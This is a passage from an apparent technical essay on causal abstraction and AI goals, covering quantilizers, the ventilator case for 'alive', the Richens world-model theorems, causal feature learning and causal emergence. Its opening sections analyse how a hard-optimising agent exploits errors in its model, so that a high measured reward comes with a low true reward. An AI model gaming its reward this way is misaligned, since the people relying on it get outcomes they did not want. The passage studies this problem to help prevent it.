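Another option is to let the agent choose freely but penalise it for departing from the usual distribution of implementations. A common penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages, over the agent's own choices, the logarithm of how many times more likely than usual each choice is. This penalty can be weak. Suppose an agent takes the most overrated implementations, which together usually have a probability of one in a million, and raises their probability to 1%. The KL divergence is only about 0.08. If errors are normal with standard deviation 1, the agent's estimated value rises by about 0.05, so a moderate penalty deters it. With the heavy-tailed errors described earlier, each of these implementations is overrated by at least 1,000, and the estimated value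 rises by at least 10. According to Majka and El-Mhamdi, *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows more generally that if the reward is heavy-tailed, there is always a policy with an arbitrarily high measured reward, a low penalty and a low true reward.

A stricter rule limits the factor by which the agent can raise any implementation's usual probability. For example, the agent might choose at random from the best-looking 1% of usual implementations, which is the idea behind the AI researcher Jessica Taylor's "quantilizers". No implementation then becomes more than 100 times as likely as before, so the expected error is at most 100 times the average error. In the room, that means one uncomfortable person instead of ten. But the agent will rarely find anything much better than what people already do, because the rule restricts unusual implementations even when they are harmless, as the first underfloor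 heating system was. The rule also requires a good estimate of how often rare implementations occur, which is hard to get from so few examples.

The modeller could instead make the coarse variables finer. The standard deviation of the ten cells' temperatures is 0 in the even pattern and 33 degrees in the uneven one, so a coarse model that included it could predict that nobody would be comfortable at 120 and 10. This corrects the mistake and leaves the agent free to use unusual methods that keep the temperature even. But optimization then exploits whatever the model still omits. A burner might hold every cell at 21 while filling the room with carbon monoxide, and a model with no variable for air quality would rate it as highly as a safe heater that did the same. Finer variables therefore help most with dangers people can name in advance, while limits on unusual implementations also offer some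 protection against dangers nobody has thought of.

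## What happens when an agent gains new interventions

The remedies for an agent that searches hard assume a fixed list of possible actions. But agents gain new actions by inventing tools or learning to control things they could previously only watch. An abstraction map that was exact for the old actions may fail for the new ones, and a word such as "alive" may turn out to have two meanings that nobody had needed to tell apart.

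### Exactness is relative to the allowed interventions

The definition of an exact transformation imposes one equation for each allowed low-level intervention. If we remove an intervention, we remove its equation, and the others still hold. A map that is exact for a set of interventions is therefore exact for every subset of it. (The modeller also has to drop any high-level intervention that no longer has a low-level counterpart, so that ω remains surjective.)

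Each new intervention adds equations that an exact map must satisfy. If the low-level variables stay the same and the agent keeps all its old interventions, the set of exact maps can only shrink or stay the same. The map that leaves every state unchanged and the map that sends every state to a single point always remain exact, but neither is much use. New interventions can rule out the useful maps between these extremes.

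This rule does not cover an agent that loses some interventions while gaining others, because neither the old set nor the new one then contains the other. If a new tool introduces new micro-variables, the modeller has to extend the old maps to cover them before the rule can apply.

### Three kinds of failure

A new intervention may have no high-level image, as when the campaign gains the power to control how a single voter votes. The agent can discover this without an experiment, because Beckers and Halpern's rule derives the image from τ alone. The agent cannot plan that action in the coarse model, but it can still predict the outcome in the fine model and evaluate it with the pulled-back utility.

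Alternatively, the intervention may have an image, but the two models disagree about its effects. In the energy example, this happens when the agent changes an object's mass. The agent can discover the disagreement only by comparing the models' predictions. The pulled-back utility is again unaffected, because the formulas for the two energies still hold.

The failure that matters most for values occurs when a new intervention separates two variables that had always moved together. Abstraction maps that fitted the old evidence equally well then give different results, so the agent may have a perfect low-level model and still not know which utility function to use. Beckers and Halpern accept that their models A and B, which differ on whether X₁ causes X₂, work the same way as long as the allowed interventions keep the two variables equal.

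### The ventilator

Let H be 1 if a person's heart is beating and B be 1 if their brain is functioning. Before mechanical ventilators, the heart and brain stopped within minutes of each other. A person without brain function stops breathing, and the heart then runs out of oxygen. A person without a heartbeat soon loses brain function. Apart from those few minutes, every available intervention left H and B equal.

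Suppose the coarse model has a variable A for "alive" and a variable R for whether the person can respond to others, with R = A. In the fine model, R = B. The modeller can define A as H or as B, and both maps are exact for the old interventions. Saving someone's life sets A to 1 under either definition, and killing them sets it to 0.

The heart has its own pacemaker, so it can keep beating after the brain has stopped if it gets enough oxygen. A ventilator supplies that oxygen by pushing air into the lungs, which makes do(H = 1, B = 0) possible. If A means H, the image of this intervention is do(A = 1), and the coarse model wrongly predicts that the patient can respond. If A means B, the image is do(A = 0), and the model correctly predicts that the patient can't respond, so only this map stays exact.

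Because ω is derived from τ by a rule, the modeller can't keep the H map by pairing the ventilator with do(A = 1, R = 0), as if the machine had directly switched off the patient's ability to respond.

Now add a variable W for whether the body stays warm, which depends on circulation and so on H.

| Heartbeat and brain function | Responds (R) | Warm (W) | A read as H | A read as B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
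| H = 1, B = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| H = 0, B = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H = 1, B = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The H map makes the wrong prediction about response, and the B map makes the wrong prediction about warmth. No other two-valued definition of A can do better, because it has to give the patient on the ventilator the same value as one of the other two rows, and each of those rows has different effects from the patient's. The concept has to split, either into a variable with three values or into H and B.

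Suppose being alive has a utility of 1 and being dead has a utility of 0. The two pulled-back utilities agree in the first two rows, but in the third they are 1 and 0. If ventilation also lowers utility by 0.1, ventilating a patient with no brain function is worth 0.9 under the first utility and −0.1 under the second, while stopping is worth 0 under both. An agent with the first utility would therefore ventilate such patients indefinitely, while an agent with the second would never ventilate them.

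We cannot tell from people's past choices which reading they meant. Every old intervention made H equal to B with certainty, so every option had the same expected utility under both readings, and both predict the same choices. Observing more of these choices would not settle the question. Asking people about a case they have never faced might help, but they may not have settled views about it, and they may disagree with each other.

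### Whether causal fit should decide

When response is the only effect in the model, the argument for reading "alive" as B is that the agent can keep planning with its coarse model as before. Causal fit also gives the right answer for the barometer. Once the agent can push the mercury up, wet streets still depend on the weather and not on the mercury, so causal fit favours the weather, which is what the agent wanted all along. Causal fit probably works here because people form many of their concepts to predict and control things, so the variable that keeps a concept's old effects is a reasonable guess at what they meant.

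However, which reading fits better depends on which effects the modeller includes. B fits better in a model with response alone, H fits better in a model with warmth alone, and neither fits better in a model with both. Someone has to decide which effects are important before using causal fit to choose between the readings, and that decision is partly a judgement about value.

Causal fit can also favour something that people do not value. Some people believe on religious grounds that a person is alive as long as their heart beats, and they can accept that response depends on the brain without changing their view. An agent that uses the H reading can still choose well by that standard, since the fine model still gives the correct expected utility for each action. "Alive" is a poor variable for coarse planning because the abstraction is not exact, but that doesn't show that the utility function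 is mistaken.

Legal definitions of death don't follow from causal facts alone either. Under the Uniform Determination of Death Act of 1981 in the United States, someone is legally dead if either their circulation and breathing or all functions of their entire brain have irreversibly stopped. A patient who meets the brain condition is therefore legally dead even if a ventilator keeps their heart beating. This result comes from listing two conditions rather than from finding a single variable with the right effects.

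If people value life only for what it makes possible, such as responding to their family, the agent could assign utility to those things directly and would not need to decide what counts as "alive". If they value life for its own sake, its effects are irrelevant. Causal fit helps most when people value life largely for its effects but cannot list them all. In that case, it is evidence about what they would say on reflection, and a clear answer from them should override it.

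### Soft interventions

The interventions in these examples are hard, meaning that they set variables to constants. Hard interventions are sometimes too crude to describe what a low-level change does to the coarse model. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (Massidda, Geiger and colleagues, 2022) also allows soft interventions, which replace a variable's equation with another that may depend only on the old equation's causes.

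One example is a circuit that adds two binary digits. The low-level model stores the sum as two bits, and the high-level model stores it as a single number. For the four possible inputs, the sums are 0, 1, 1 and 2. Fixing the last bit at 1 changes them to 1, 1, 1 and 3. Setting the high-level sum to a constant (a hard intervention) can't reproduce these results, but replacing its equation with "sum = 2 × first input × second input + 1" (a soft intervention) can.

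Reading "alive" as "has a heartbeat" still fails under this method, because the coarse model predicts a response whenever A is 1, whatever new equation the agent gives A. The modeller could also change the equation for R, but that equation would then have to include the information about brain function that A leaves out.

Soft interventions can also create their own ambiguity about which high-level intervention matches a low-level one. In another example from Massidda and colleagues, the low-level variables are whole numbers and the high-level variables record only whether each number is even. Two of the numbers are never both odd. A soft intervention replaces a third number with their sum. The high-level counterpart could be "the third is even if the first two are both even" or "the third is even if the first two are both even or both odd". These rules differ only when the first two numbers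 are both odd, which never happens, so an ordinary comparison of the models cannot tell them apart.

Massidda and colleagues remove the ambiguity by requiring the equations to match in every state, including those the model never reaches. Since the sum of two odd numbers is even, only the second rule passes. The two readings of "alive" also differed only in a state that had never occurred, but matching equations can't settle which one to use, because no equation in the fine model determines how much people value a beating heart without brain function.

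A wider class of interventions also makes exactness harder to achieve, because the map must meet another condition for each low-level intervention added. Geiger and colleagues' interventionals include all soft interventions, which in turn include all hard ones, so a map that is exact for hard interventions may fail for either wider class.

### Refining the coarse model

The modeller can replace A with H and B. This restores exactness in the ventilator case, and enough refinement will always restore it, because the fine model is an exact transformation of itself. But refinement leaves gaps in the utility function. The old function gives values only for H = B = 1 and H = B = 0, so somebody has to supply values for H = 1, B = 0 and, if it becomes possible, for H = 0, B = 1.

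The number of states without an assigned utility can grow quickly. If ten two-valued variables had always moved together and the agent learns to set each one separately, the two old states become 1,024, and the old utility function assigns no value to 1,022 of them. People would have to rely on a simplifying assumption, for instance that each variable contributes a fixed amount. The old evidence can't test that assumption, because it shows at most the total contribution of all ten.

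The modeller could also make the B map exact again by dropping warmth from the coarse model. But the model's perfect predictions could then hide the fact that it leaves out something people care about, as with Disease 1 in the cholesterol example.

### Model splintering and concept extrapolation

*Generalised models*, by the AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong, uses the term "model splintering" for problems that arise when an agent moves from one imperfect model to another. One such problem is losing a variable the agent values, as happened when the agent heating a room moved to a molecular model. Splintering is broader than the ventilator problem because it can also happen when an agent learns more or meets unfamiliar circumstances without gaining new interventions.

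Armstrong calls the task of extending a goal or concept to the new model "concept extrapolation". In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he places the cases on a continuum. At one end is a car painted a new colour, which is obviously still a car. At the other end are extreme changes in the agent's basic categories, where he says "it's really not clear what to do". The barometer case is close to the painted car, since hardly anyone would doubt what was wanted. The ventilator case is further along, because people who agree on all the facts can still disagree.

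A single framework for the whole continuum would be valuable, if only because an agent could use it to identify which kind of case it faces. Armstrong has worked on one using category theory. He lists among its weaknesses that transitions between models are "not so easy to understand", but these transitions are the part that an agent with a newly ambiguous goal would need most.

### Caution outside the old set

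An agent that can't extend a concept confidently could avoid the new interventions, but avoiding all of them would do harm. If it refused to use ventilators because it was unsure whether a patient without brain function is alive, it would let many patients with functioning brains die, and they are the majority of patients on ventilators. A better rule would restrict only the outcomes on which the candidate utility functions disagree. To follow this rule, the agent has to know what the candidates are, and any two variables that have always moved together might each give a different one.

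When the agent does face such an outcome, an instruction to be cautious may not determine what it should do, because two recognised ways of being careful can lead to opposite choices. In the earlier example, ventilating a patient with no brain function is worth either 0.9 or −0.1, and stopping is worth 0. An agent that maximises the worst possible result stops, because 0 is better than −0.1. An agent that minimises its greatest possible regret continues, because ventilating can be worse than stopping by only 0.1, while stopping can be worse than ventilating by 0.9.

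The choice is easier if the agent can ask someone. It can turn off a ventilator tomorrow, but it may not be able to restart a heart that has stopped. Using the new intervention is therefore the cautious choice here, and the agent should normally keep the ventilator on until it gets an answer.

### Whether capable agents must have causal models

An agent with a good enough causal model could foresee some of these splits. Before anyone built a ventilator, it would know that responsiveness depends on the brain and warmth on circulation. Two recent theorems concern how much of this causal knowledge a capable agent must have.

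*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes a decision after observing part of its environment. Other people or events then change the environment through local interventions, which alter a variable's value by a rule that does not depend on other variables, such as setting it to a constant or adding 3 to it. The paper proves that, for almost all decision tasks of this kind, the optimal decisions under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and probabilities for every variable that influences the utility. If the agent is only nearly optimal, its decisions determine an approximate causal model, whose error grows in proportion to the agent's regret when the regret is small.

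The proof uses the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent earns 1 for correctly guessing whether Y is 0 or 1. With probability q, we set another variable, X, to 0 and let Y respond. Otherwise, we set Y to 1. The agent should guess 0 only if q × P(Y = 0 | do(X = 0)) is greater than 0.5. If it switches its guess when q reaches 0.8, then P(Y = 0 | do(X = 0)) must be 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. We can therefore work out a causal effect of X on Y from the agent's guesses alone. Repeating this with other mixtures of interventions reveals the rest of the model.

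Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that pursue many goals in one environment. Each goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, and the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, an observer can recover it from the agent's policy with an error of at most

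√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 when n is 101 and about 0.0075 when n is 10,001. So an agent that reliably achieves long sequences of goals must have, at least implicitly, an accurate model of what its actions do. The result does not extend to agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that even optimal behaviour by such an agent need not reveal anything about these probabilities.

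These results make it less likely that a highly capable agent would be ignorant of the relevant causes. An agent that predicts patients' responses well, however people alter heartbeat and brain function, must have learned that response depends on the brain. But the 2024 theorem applies only if the agent can cope with interventions on each variable separately. An agent that has only faced cases in which H and B change together could perform perfectly without knowing which of them matters.

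The 2025 theorem is similarly limited to the actions and states that the environment already contains, and it assumes that the agent can reach every state from every other. Before ventilators, nobody could reach the state H = 1, B = 0. Richens and colleagues also point out that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one, so an agent could excel at everything people ask of it today and still be unprepared for a new tool.

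Both theorems also assume conditions that many real agents don't meet. Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that its utility depends on. This excludes a doctor's decision to ventilate a patient, although they expect their result to extend to such cases. They also exclude changes that add new variables. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent observes the whole state of its environment. Their theorem shows that the agent's policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan.

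Neither theorem shows that a capable agent must know what people want. Richens and Everitt take the utility function as given, and Richens and colleagues do the same with the goals. Richens and Everitt prove that a good causal model is enough to find good decisions for any utility function over the model's variables. An agent that knew exactly what the heart and the brain do could therefore pursue either reading of "alive" equally well.

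## Finding macro-variables in low-level data

In the examples so far, somebody has supplied the coarse variables. An agent with only low-level measurements must construct them itself. Krzysztof Chalupka, Pietro Perona and Frederick Eberhardt developed a method for this at Caltech, called causal feature learning. It uses no utility function, so it also gives some idea of how far causal structure alone can identify the distinctions people care about.

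### Grouping causes and effects

The method starts with a low-level cause X and a low-level effect Y, each with an enormous number of possible values. X might be an image, and Y the activity of a hundred neurons in someone looking at it. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2015), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, give one rule for each:

- Two causes x₁ and x₂ belong together if P(y | do(x₁)) = P(y | do(x₂)) for every effect y.
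- Two effects y₁ and y₂ belong together if P(y₁ | do(x)) = P(y₂ | do(x)) for every cause x.

Each group of causes becomes one value of a macro-variable C, and each group of effects becomes one value of a macro-variable E. Every way of setting C to a given value has the same effect on Y, so the effect of setting C is never ambiguous. Total cholesterol would fail the first rule, because different ways of setting it to the same value can have different effects. Chalupka and colleagues prove that no coarser grouping preserves everything about how X affects Y.

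A test of the method used 100 simulated neurons. A horizontal bar in an image made half of the neurons fire together in a pulse with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar made the same neurons fire rhythmically with probability 0.8. The other half did not respond to the images and fired in their own rhythm half the time. From 10,000 images and responses, the method recovered the four kinds of image (no bar, either bar or both) and the four kinds of response. An algorithm that only clustered similar responses would have split each kind of response in two because of the irrelevant rhythm.

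A researcher interested only in the pulse can merge the four responses into "pulse" and "no pulse". Regrouping the images to match then leaves two groups, those with a horizontal bar and those without. An effect with ten values allows about 116,000 such mergers, so trying them all takes a lot of computation, but a researcher who knows which differences matter can choose the right one without searching. *Automated Macro-scale Causal Hypothesis Formation Based on Micro-scale Observation* (Chalupka, 2017) therefore calls macro-variables task-specific and rejects the idea that there is one true set of variables for describing the world. But once somebody has chosen the cause and effect to study, the probabilities alone determine the groups.

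### Using observations to save experiments

Applying the rules directly would take an experiment for every value of X, and a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has about 10³⁰ possible values. The method therefore begins with observational data and groups values of X that have the same P(Y | x). The researcher then experiments on one representative of each group and merges the groups whose representatives have the same effects.

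*Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) gives an example. A hidden factor, present half the time, puts a vertical bar in an image and, independently of the bar, makes a behaviour more likely. A second hidden factor adds a horizontal bar, and seeing this bar makes the behaviour more likely. Suppose the behaviour has probability 0.1 after images with no bar, 0.4 with only a horizontal bar, 0.5 with only a vertical bar and 0.8 with both, so that observation gives four groups of images. When an experimenter chooses the image, the vertical bar no longer carries information about the first factor. The probability is then 0.6 with a horizontal bar and 0.3 without one, whether or not there is a vertical bar. Four experiments, one for each group, are enough to show that only the horizontal bar is a cause.

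This shortcut goes wrong if an observational group contains causes with different effects. Suppose a hidden factor is present half the time. Image A appears twice as often when the factor is present as when it is absent, and image B appears equally often either way. After A, the behaviour occurs 50% of the time with the factor and 20% without it. After B, it occurs 50% of the time with the factor and 30% without it. An observer sees the behaviour follow each image 40% of the time, so groups the two images together. But if an experimenter shows the images at random, the behaviour follows A 35% of the time and B 40% of the time.

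The causal coarsening theorem is meant to show that researchers can ignore such cases. According to the theorem, they may have to merge observational groups but never split them, except in a set of cases of measure zero. Drawing a model's probabilities at random from a continuous range would produce an exception with probability zero, although Chalupka and colleagues construct some to show that they exist. Images A and B have the same observed rate only because the hidden factor is present exactly half the time. If it were present 60% of the time, their observed rates would be 42.5% and 42%.

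The 2014 and 2015 papers overstate the theorem by claiming that it holds for almost all models that produce a given observational grouping. In most models where A and B have the same observed rate, their causal effects differ. The group later acknowledged an error in its original theorem. *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (Kinney and Watson, 2020) quotes a later version that covers all possible models. This version is true but weak, because in almost all models no two images have exactly the same observed rate, so there is nothing to group.

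Similar algebra gives a more useful guarantee, which applies when every image can occur with every combination of hidden factors. If the way those factors affect the image and the behaviour stays fixed and only the factors' frequencies vary, two images with different causal effects will have the same observed rates only at exceptional frequencies.

Near-ties are a bigger practical problem than exact ties because they do not have measure zero. Distinguishing 42.5% from 42% with reasonable confidence would take roughly 80,000 observations of each image. A researcher with less data would probably group the images and test only one. Testing several representatives of each group would catch some of these mistakes.

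### Recovering El Niño

Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues (2016), in *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning*, applied the method to 13,140 pairs of maps of the equatorial Pacific from 1979 to 2014. Each pair has one map of east–west wind and one of sea surface temperature. The maps show weekly averages on a 9-by-55 grid, and the weeks overlap.

The researchers first trained a neural network to predict the temperature map from the wind map. They clustered its predictions to get four wind states, treating equal average temperatures as a sign of equal distributions. For each temperature map, they then estimated how common similar maps were under each wind state, and clustered these estimates to get four temperature states. The algorithm had no information about when El Niño had occurred.

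Two of the four temperature states matched El Niño and its cold counterpart, La Niña. The usual definition of El Niño requires a temperature more than 0.5°C above normal in one region of the Pacific. About 75% of the maps in the El Niño state passed this threshold, and about 85% of those in the La Niña state passed the corresponding threshold for cold. For strong El Niño episodes, above 1.5°C, the paper gives about 25% in one place and over 50% in another. These figures measure how many of the maps in each state fit its label, but not how many El Niño weeks the algorithm put in other states.

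Two checks suggest that the relation between wind and temperature was essential to the result. A standard clustering algorithm that ignored this relation never identified El Niño and La Niña more precisely, even with 16 clusters. Shuffling the maps in time destroyed the relation. The temperature states then had nearly the same probabilities under every wind state, and none corresponded to El Niño.

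The study used only observations, so it completed the first stage of the method but not the second, and did not test whether the wind states cause the temperature states. Sea temperatures also affect the winds, and the coarsening theorem does not cover such feedback. Chalupka and colleagues suggest changing the wind in a detailed climate model to see whether El Niño becomes more likely.

People with different preferences can share a causal grouping, which is an advantage over a grouping based on somebody's preferences. For example, the study cites research finding that El Niño may briefly reduce economic activity in Australia and Indonesia but increase growth in the United States. People in these countries could use the same coarse model and assign opposite utilities to its states.

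### Aiming at a learned variable

An agent that has learned a macro-variable can search for low-level states that give the variable a desired value. As with other approximate abstractions, this search tends to find the model's mistakes. In the 2014 paper's example with images of bars, the researchers trained a neural network to recognise the visual cause of the behaviour, then used it to find the smallest change to an image that would add or remove that cause.

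At first, almost 40% of the changes failed, meaning that the network classified the altered image as having the desired effect but the true effect had not changed. The researchers then added the altered images to the training data with their correct labels, retrained the network and repeated the process. After twenty rounds, about 6% failed. They used the same procedure on handwritten digits, with people judging whether each altered image had become a different digit.

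The first network had learned from ordinary images, while the search produced unusual ones. Correcting the network took new experiments on the images the search found. Such experiments are easy to run on pictures of bars, but an agent trying to improve people's health could do real harm with its experiments.

### When one group contains both good and bad outcomes

Kinney and Watson object that causal feature learning can ignore differences that matter to people. In their invented example, a person chooses between smoking Marlboros, smoking another brand and not smoking. Each cell of the table gives the probability of dying at a certain age, followed by the utility of that outcome.

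| Choice | Before 50 | 50–69 | 70–89 | 90 or later | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | 0.026; −950 | 0.25; 1,100 | 0.698; 2,100 | 0.026; 2,150 | 1,772.00 |
| Other brand | 0.024; −990 | 0.25; 1,050 | 0.702; 2,050 | 0.024; 2,145 | 1,729.32 |
| Not smoking | 0.001; −1,000 | 0.05; 1,000 | 0.948; 2,000 | 0.001; 2,050 | 1,947.05 |

Death before 50 and survival to 90 are equally likely under each choice, so the second rule puts them in one group. The first rule keeps the two brands separate because their probabilities differ slightly. Kinney and Watson think both results are wrong for most purposes.

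Allowing a small tolerance, as the clustering algorithms do in practice, easily deals with the second complaint. The first is more serious, but it does not affect the choice between these three options. Effects in the same group always occur in equal proportions, so an agent can give the group their average utility and still calculate every expected utility exactly. For Marlboro smokers, the group has an average utility of 600 (the mean of −950 and 2,150) and a probability of 0.052, so it contributes 0.052 × 600 = 31.2 to the expected utility, the same as the two outcomes contribute separately. Averaging failed for the reservoir because the agent controlled the proportions, whereas no available choice can change them here.

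A new option could make the old grouping misleading. Suppose a drug moves 2% of Marlboro smokers from death at 70–89 to death at 90 or later, which raises expected utility by 1. A poison moves the same 2% to death before 50, which lowers it by 61. If the agent still puts deaths before 50 and deaths at 90 or later in one group with an average utility of 600, it calculates a loss of 30 in both cases. The agent could split the group by running the method again with the drug and the poison among the causes, but it would have to do this before relying on the coarse model.

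Merging causes can lead to a bad choice even without new options. In a simulation by Kinney and Watson, two observed values of the cause have the same probability distribution over outcomes, but the expected utilities calculated from these probabilities are 4.5 for one value and 7.5 for the other, because the utility function depends on the cause as well as the outcome, as it did for the wetland's owner. Causal feature learning groups the two values at its observational stage, and its later experiments can merge groups but not split them. No average utility for the group can fix this, because the agent decides which value occurs. One solution is to include whatever people value about the cause in the effect variable Y, so that the method keeps the two values apart, but this requires knowing what people value before the grouping begins.

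### Grouping by utility

Kinney and Watson's alternative, pragmatic causal feature learning, uses the utility function to form the groups. Two causes belong together if both have the highest available expected utility or if neither does. Two effects belong together if they have the same utility whichever cause produces them. In the smoking example, the two brands now form one group and not smoking forms the other. The four age ranges remain separate because no two of them have the same utilities.

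Grouping the brands together is correct only while not smoking remains an option. If somebody has already decided to smoke, Marlboros are the best choice, with an expected utility of 1,772 against about 1,729, so the two brands must be in different groups. A coarse model with only "smoke" and "don't smoke" could not help that person choose a brand.

Adding an option can also change the groups. If nicotine gum became available with an expected utility of 2,000, it would be the best choice, and not smoking would join the two brands in the group of inferior options. An agent that then ran out of gum could not tell from its coarse model that not smoking was better than smoking.

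A less drastic rule would group causes only if they have the same expected utility. This would preserve the ranking of all the options, so the agent could still find the best one after losing or gaining some. But if the agent's preferences changed, it would need new groups. Kinney and Watson use a rule like this in the first, observational stage of their method.

They anticipate the objection that their method just repeats the agent's interests without discovering anything about the world, and they reply that scientific discovery is fundamentally goal-oriented. That is a good reason to let goals influence the choice of variables, but it does not justify dividing actions into the best and the rest. The agent must already have worked out which action is best before it can form these two groups, so the coarse variable saves it no effort in choosing.

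Kinney and Watson also ran their method on the El Niño data with a utility function that peaks at a sea temperature of 26°C. The method identified only one distinct wind pattern, an extreme version of the westerly winds associated with El Niño. They conclude that an agent with this utility function is highly averse to El Niño and relatively unconcerned about other weather. However, the peak is so narrow that utility is almost flat more than about 0.3°C away from it, so the agent is nearly indifferent between 27°C and 30°C. It would be more accurate to describe the agent as averse to temperatures other than 26°C.

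### Trading detail for control

Causal feature learning preserves all differences between the effects of causes, even tiny ones. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, let the user give up some of these differences in return for a simpler variable. Their method summarises a low-level cause X in a macro-variable T by minimising

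I(X; T) − β × I_c(Y | do(T)).

The first term is the number of bits that T retains about X. The second measures how much intervening on T reduces uncertainty about a chosen target Y. The user sets β, and a higher value makes the method keep more detail to gain more control over Y.

The running example is a mouse gene with four positions that may each carry a mutation, and the target is body mass. Laboratory mice are heavier than mice from wild-derived strains, and the strains have different mutations. A purely statistical summary would therefore keep mutations that merely indicate a mouse's strain. A causal summary discards them if the user knows the effects of interventions or can calculate them from the data, for instance by adjusting for strain.

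This method can produce ambiguous macro-variables, which causal feature learning is designed to avoid. When β is low, T may merge causes with different effects. Simoes and colleagues define the effect of setting T as an average over the underlying interventions, which in practice they treat as equally likely beforehand. As with Medium cholesterol, the average may be far from the effect of any single intervention.

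Zennaro and colleagues start with more information: they assume that both the fine and the coarse causal model are already available, and look for the best map between them. They offer four measures of error, and the right one depends on how someone will use the result. Suppose a laboratory estimates a health index to decide which patients need further tests. If it wants to replace its detailed model with a coarse one, the two should agree about the index, so it should measure consistency. If it needs the detailed health variables for a later calculation, such as the risk of car accidents, it should measure how much information it loses by going through the coarse model. The other two measures are for working out the effects of a high-level intervention in the detailed model.

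| Method | What it needs | What it looks for | Where values can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal feature learning | Observations and some experiments | The coarsest groups that preserve all effects | Choice of cause and effect |
| Pragmatic version | The same, plus a utility function | The best actions, and outcomes with equal utility | Definition of the groups |
| Causal information bottleneck | The effects of interventions, or data that determine them | The least detail for a given amount of control | Choice of target |
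| Zennaro and colleagues' measures | Both causal models | The map with the smallest error | Choice of measure and of the variables to test |

The methods also differ in what they guarantee. If the probabilities are known exactly, the rules of causal feature learning give each group a definite effect. An optimal solution to the bottleneck problem keeps as little detail as possible for its level of control, but Simoes and colleagues use a local search, which may miss the optimum. Zennaro and colleagues take the largest error over the combinations of variables the user chose to test, so the result does not limit the error for other combinations.

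Choosing the target Y is a weak way to express values, because the bottleneck measures control in bits, regardless of how much each outcome matters. Suppose a doctor can give either of two injections in either arm. One injection is safe and the other kills 1% of patients, and the outcome records whether the patient survives and which arm has a mark. If the four options are equally common, knowing the arm provides 1 bit of information about the outcome, while knowing the injection provides about 0.005 bits. The bottleneck retains the arm once β is above 1, but β must be over 100 before it retains the injection.

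## Causal emergence and whether high-level causes are real

All the methods for finding macro-variables assume that a coarse variable can be a cause. A sceptic could object that the molecules in a person's body follow their own equations whether or not anybody calls the result health. If only the micro-variables are causes, health and friendship might be just convenient labels, and an agent that valued them might seem to value nothing real. Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017) describes the same worry, using Romeo as an example. On the reductionist view, his desires are not the real causes of his actions and only approximate what the atoms in his brain are doing.

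### The exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim gave the worry its best-known form, which *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) sets out in three premises. Suppose a woman wants coffee and walks to the kitchen. First, her desire supervenes on her brain, meaning it could not have been different unless something physical had been different too. Second, every physical event, including the movement of her legs, has a sufficient physical cause. Third, an effect with a sufficient physical cause has no separate mental cause, because otherwise all our actions would have two full causes, like the death of a man shot by two assassins at once. So if her desire is separate from the state of her brain, it does not move her legs.

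Kim thought it obvious that what we think and feel makes a difference to the world, so he concluded that mental states must be reducible to physical ones. If so, a person's desire moves her legs because the desire is the physical cause.

*Mental causation in a physical world* (2023) notes that the argument applies beyond minds, wherever one level supervenes on another, including the whole hierarchy of the sciences. *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (2023) gives the example of a computer playing a video, where one can ask whether the cause is the activity of the chips or the video-player program. The same question applies to temperature and health.

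### Proportionate causes

Several philosophers reply that the most detailed cause is often the wrong one to name. In an example from Stephen Yablo, a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet triangle. The scarlet color was enough to make the pigeon peck, but crimson would have worked just as well. Yablo says the redness is proportionate to the effect, because it includes what mattered and nothing else.

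*Distributional Counterfactual Dependence in the Special Sciences* (2026) connects this idea with two others. James Woodward, who analyses causes in terms of interventions, ties explanation to relations between variables that stay stable as circumstances change. Peter Menzies and Christian List look for the state that makes the difference to an effect, however that state is realised. By this test, the woman's desire for coffee made the difference to her going to the kitchen, and the exact pattern of neural firing did not. She would still have gone if slightly different neurons had realised the desire, but she would have stayed where she was without it.

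The test sometimes favours finer variables. Total cholesterol is too coarse to pass, the pair of HDL and LDL does better, and adding the patient's eye colour would make the description too fine. A proportionate cause is therefore close to the target of causal feature learning, which is the coarsest grouping in which all implementations within each group have the same effects.

A follower of Kim can accept all this and still object that, if the brain state fixes the desire, the walk's dependence on the desire does not show that the desire contributes anything extra. The two sides seem to have different ideas of causation, since Kim is asking what produces the effect and Woodward is asking what would change it. An agent choosing between actions needs to know what would change the outcome, and can plan with macro-variables without settling whether they produce it.

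### Effective information

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has tried to establish a stronger claim, that a macro-variable can be a better cause than the micro-variables beneath it. He and his coauthors call this causal emergence. *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro* (Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi 2013) introduced the claim, and *When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel 2016) developed it.

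Their measure is effective information (EI). Suppose an experimenter sets a system to one of its n states, choosing each with probability 1/n, and then lets it take one step. EI is the information, in bits, that the intervention carries about the next state:

EI = H(next state) − average over states s of H(next state | do(s)).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It equals log₂ k when there are k equally likely possibilities, so it is 1 bit for a fair coin.

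Consider a system with four states. From any of the first three, it moves to one of those three at random, and from the fourth it always stays put. If the experimenter sets all four states equally often, the next state is equally likely to be any of the four, so its entropy is 2 bits. Once the starting state is known, the remaining uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, for each of the first three states and zero for the fourth. The average uncertainty is ¾ × 1.58, or about 1.19 bits, and EI is the difference, 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

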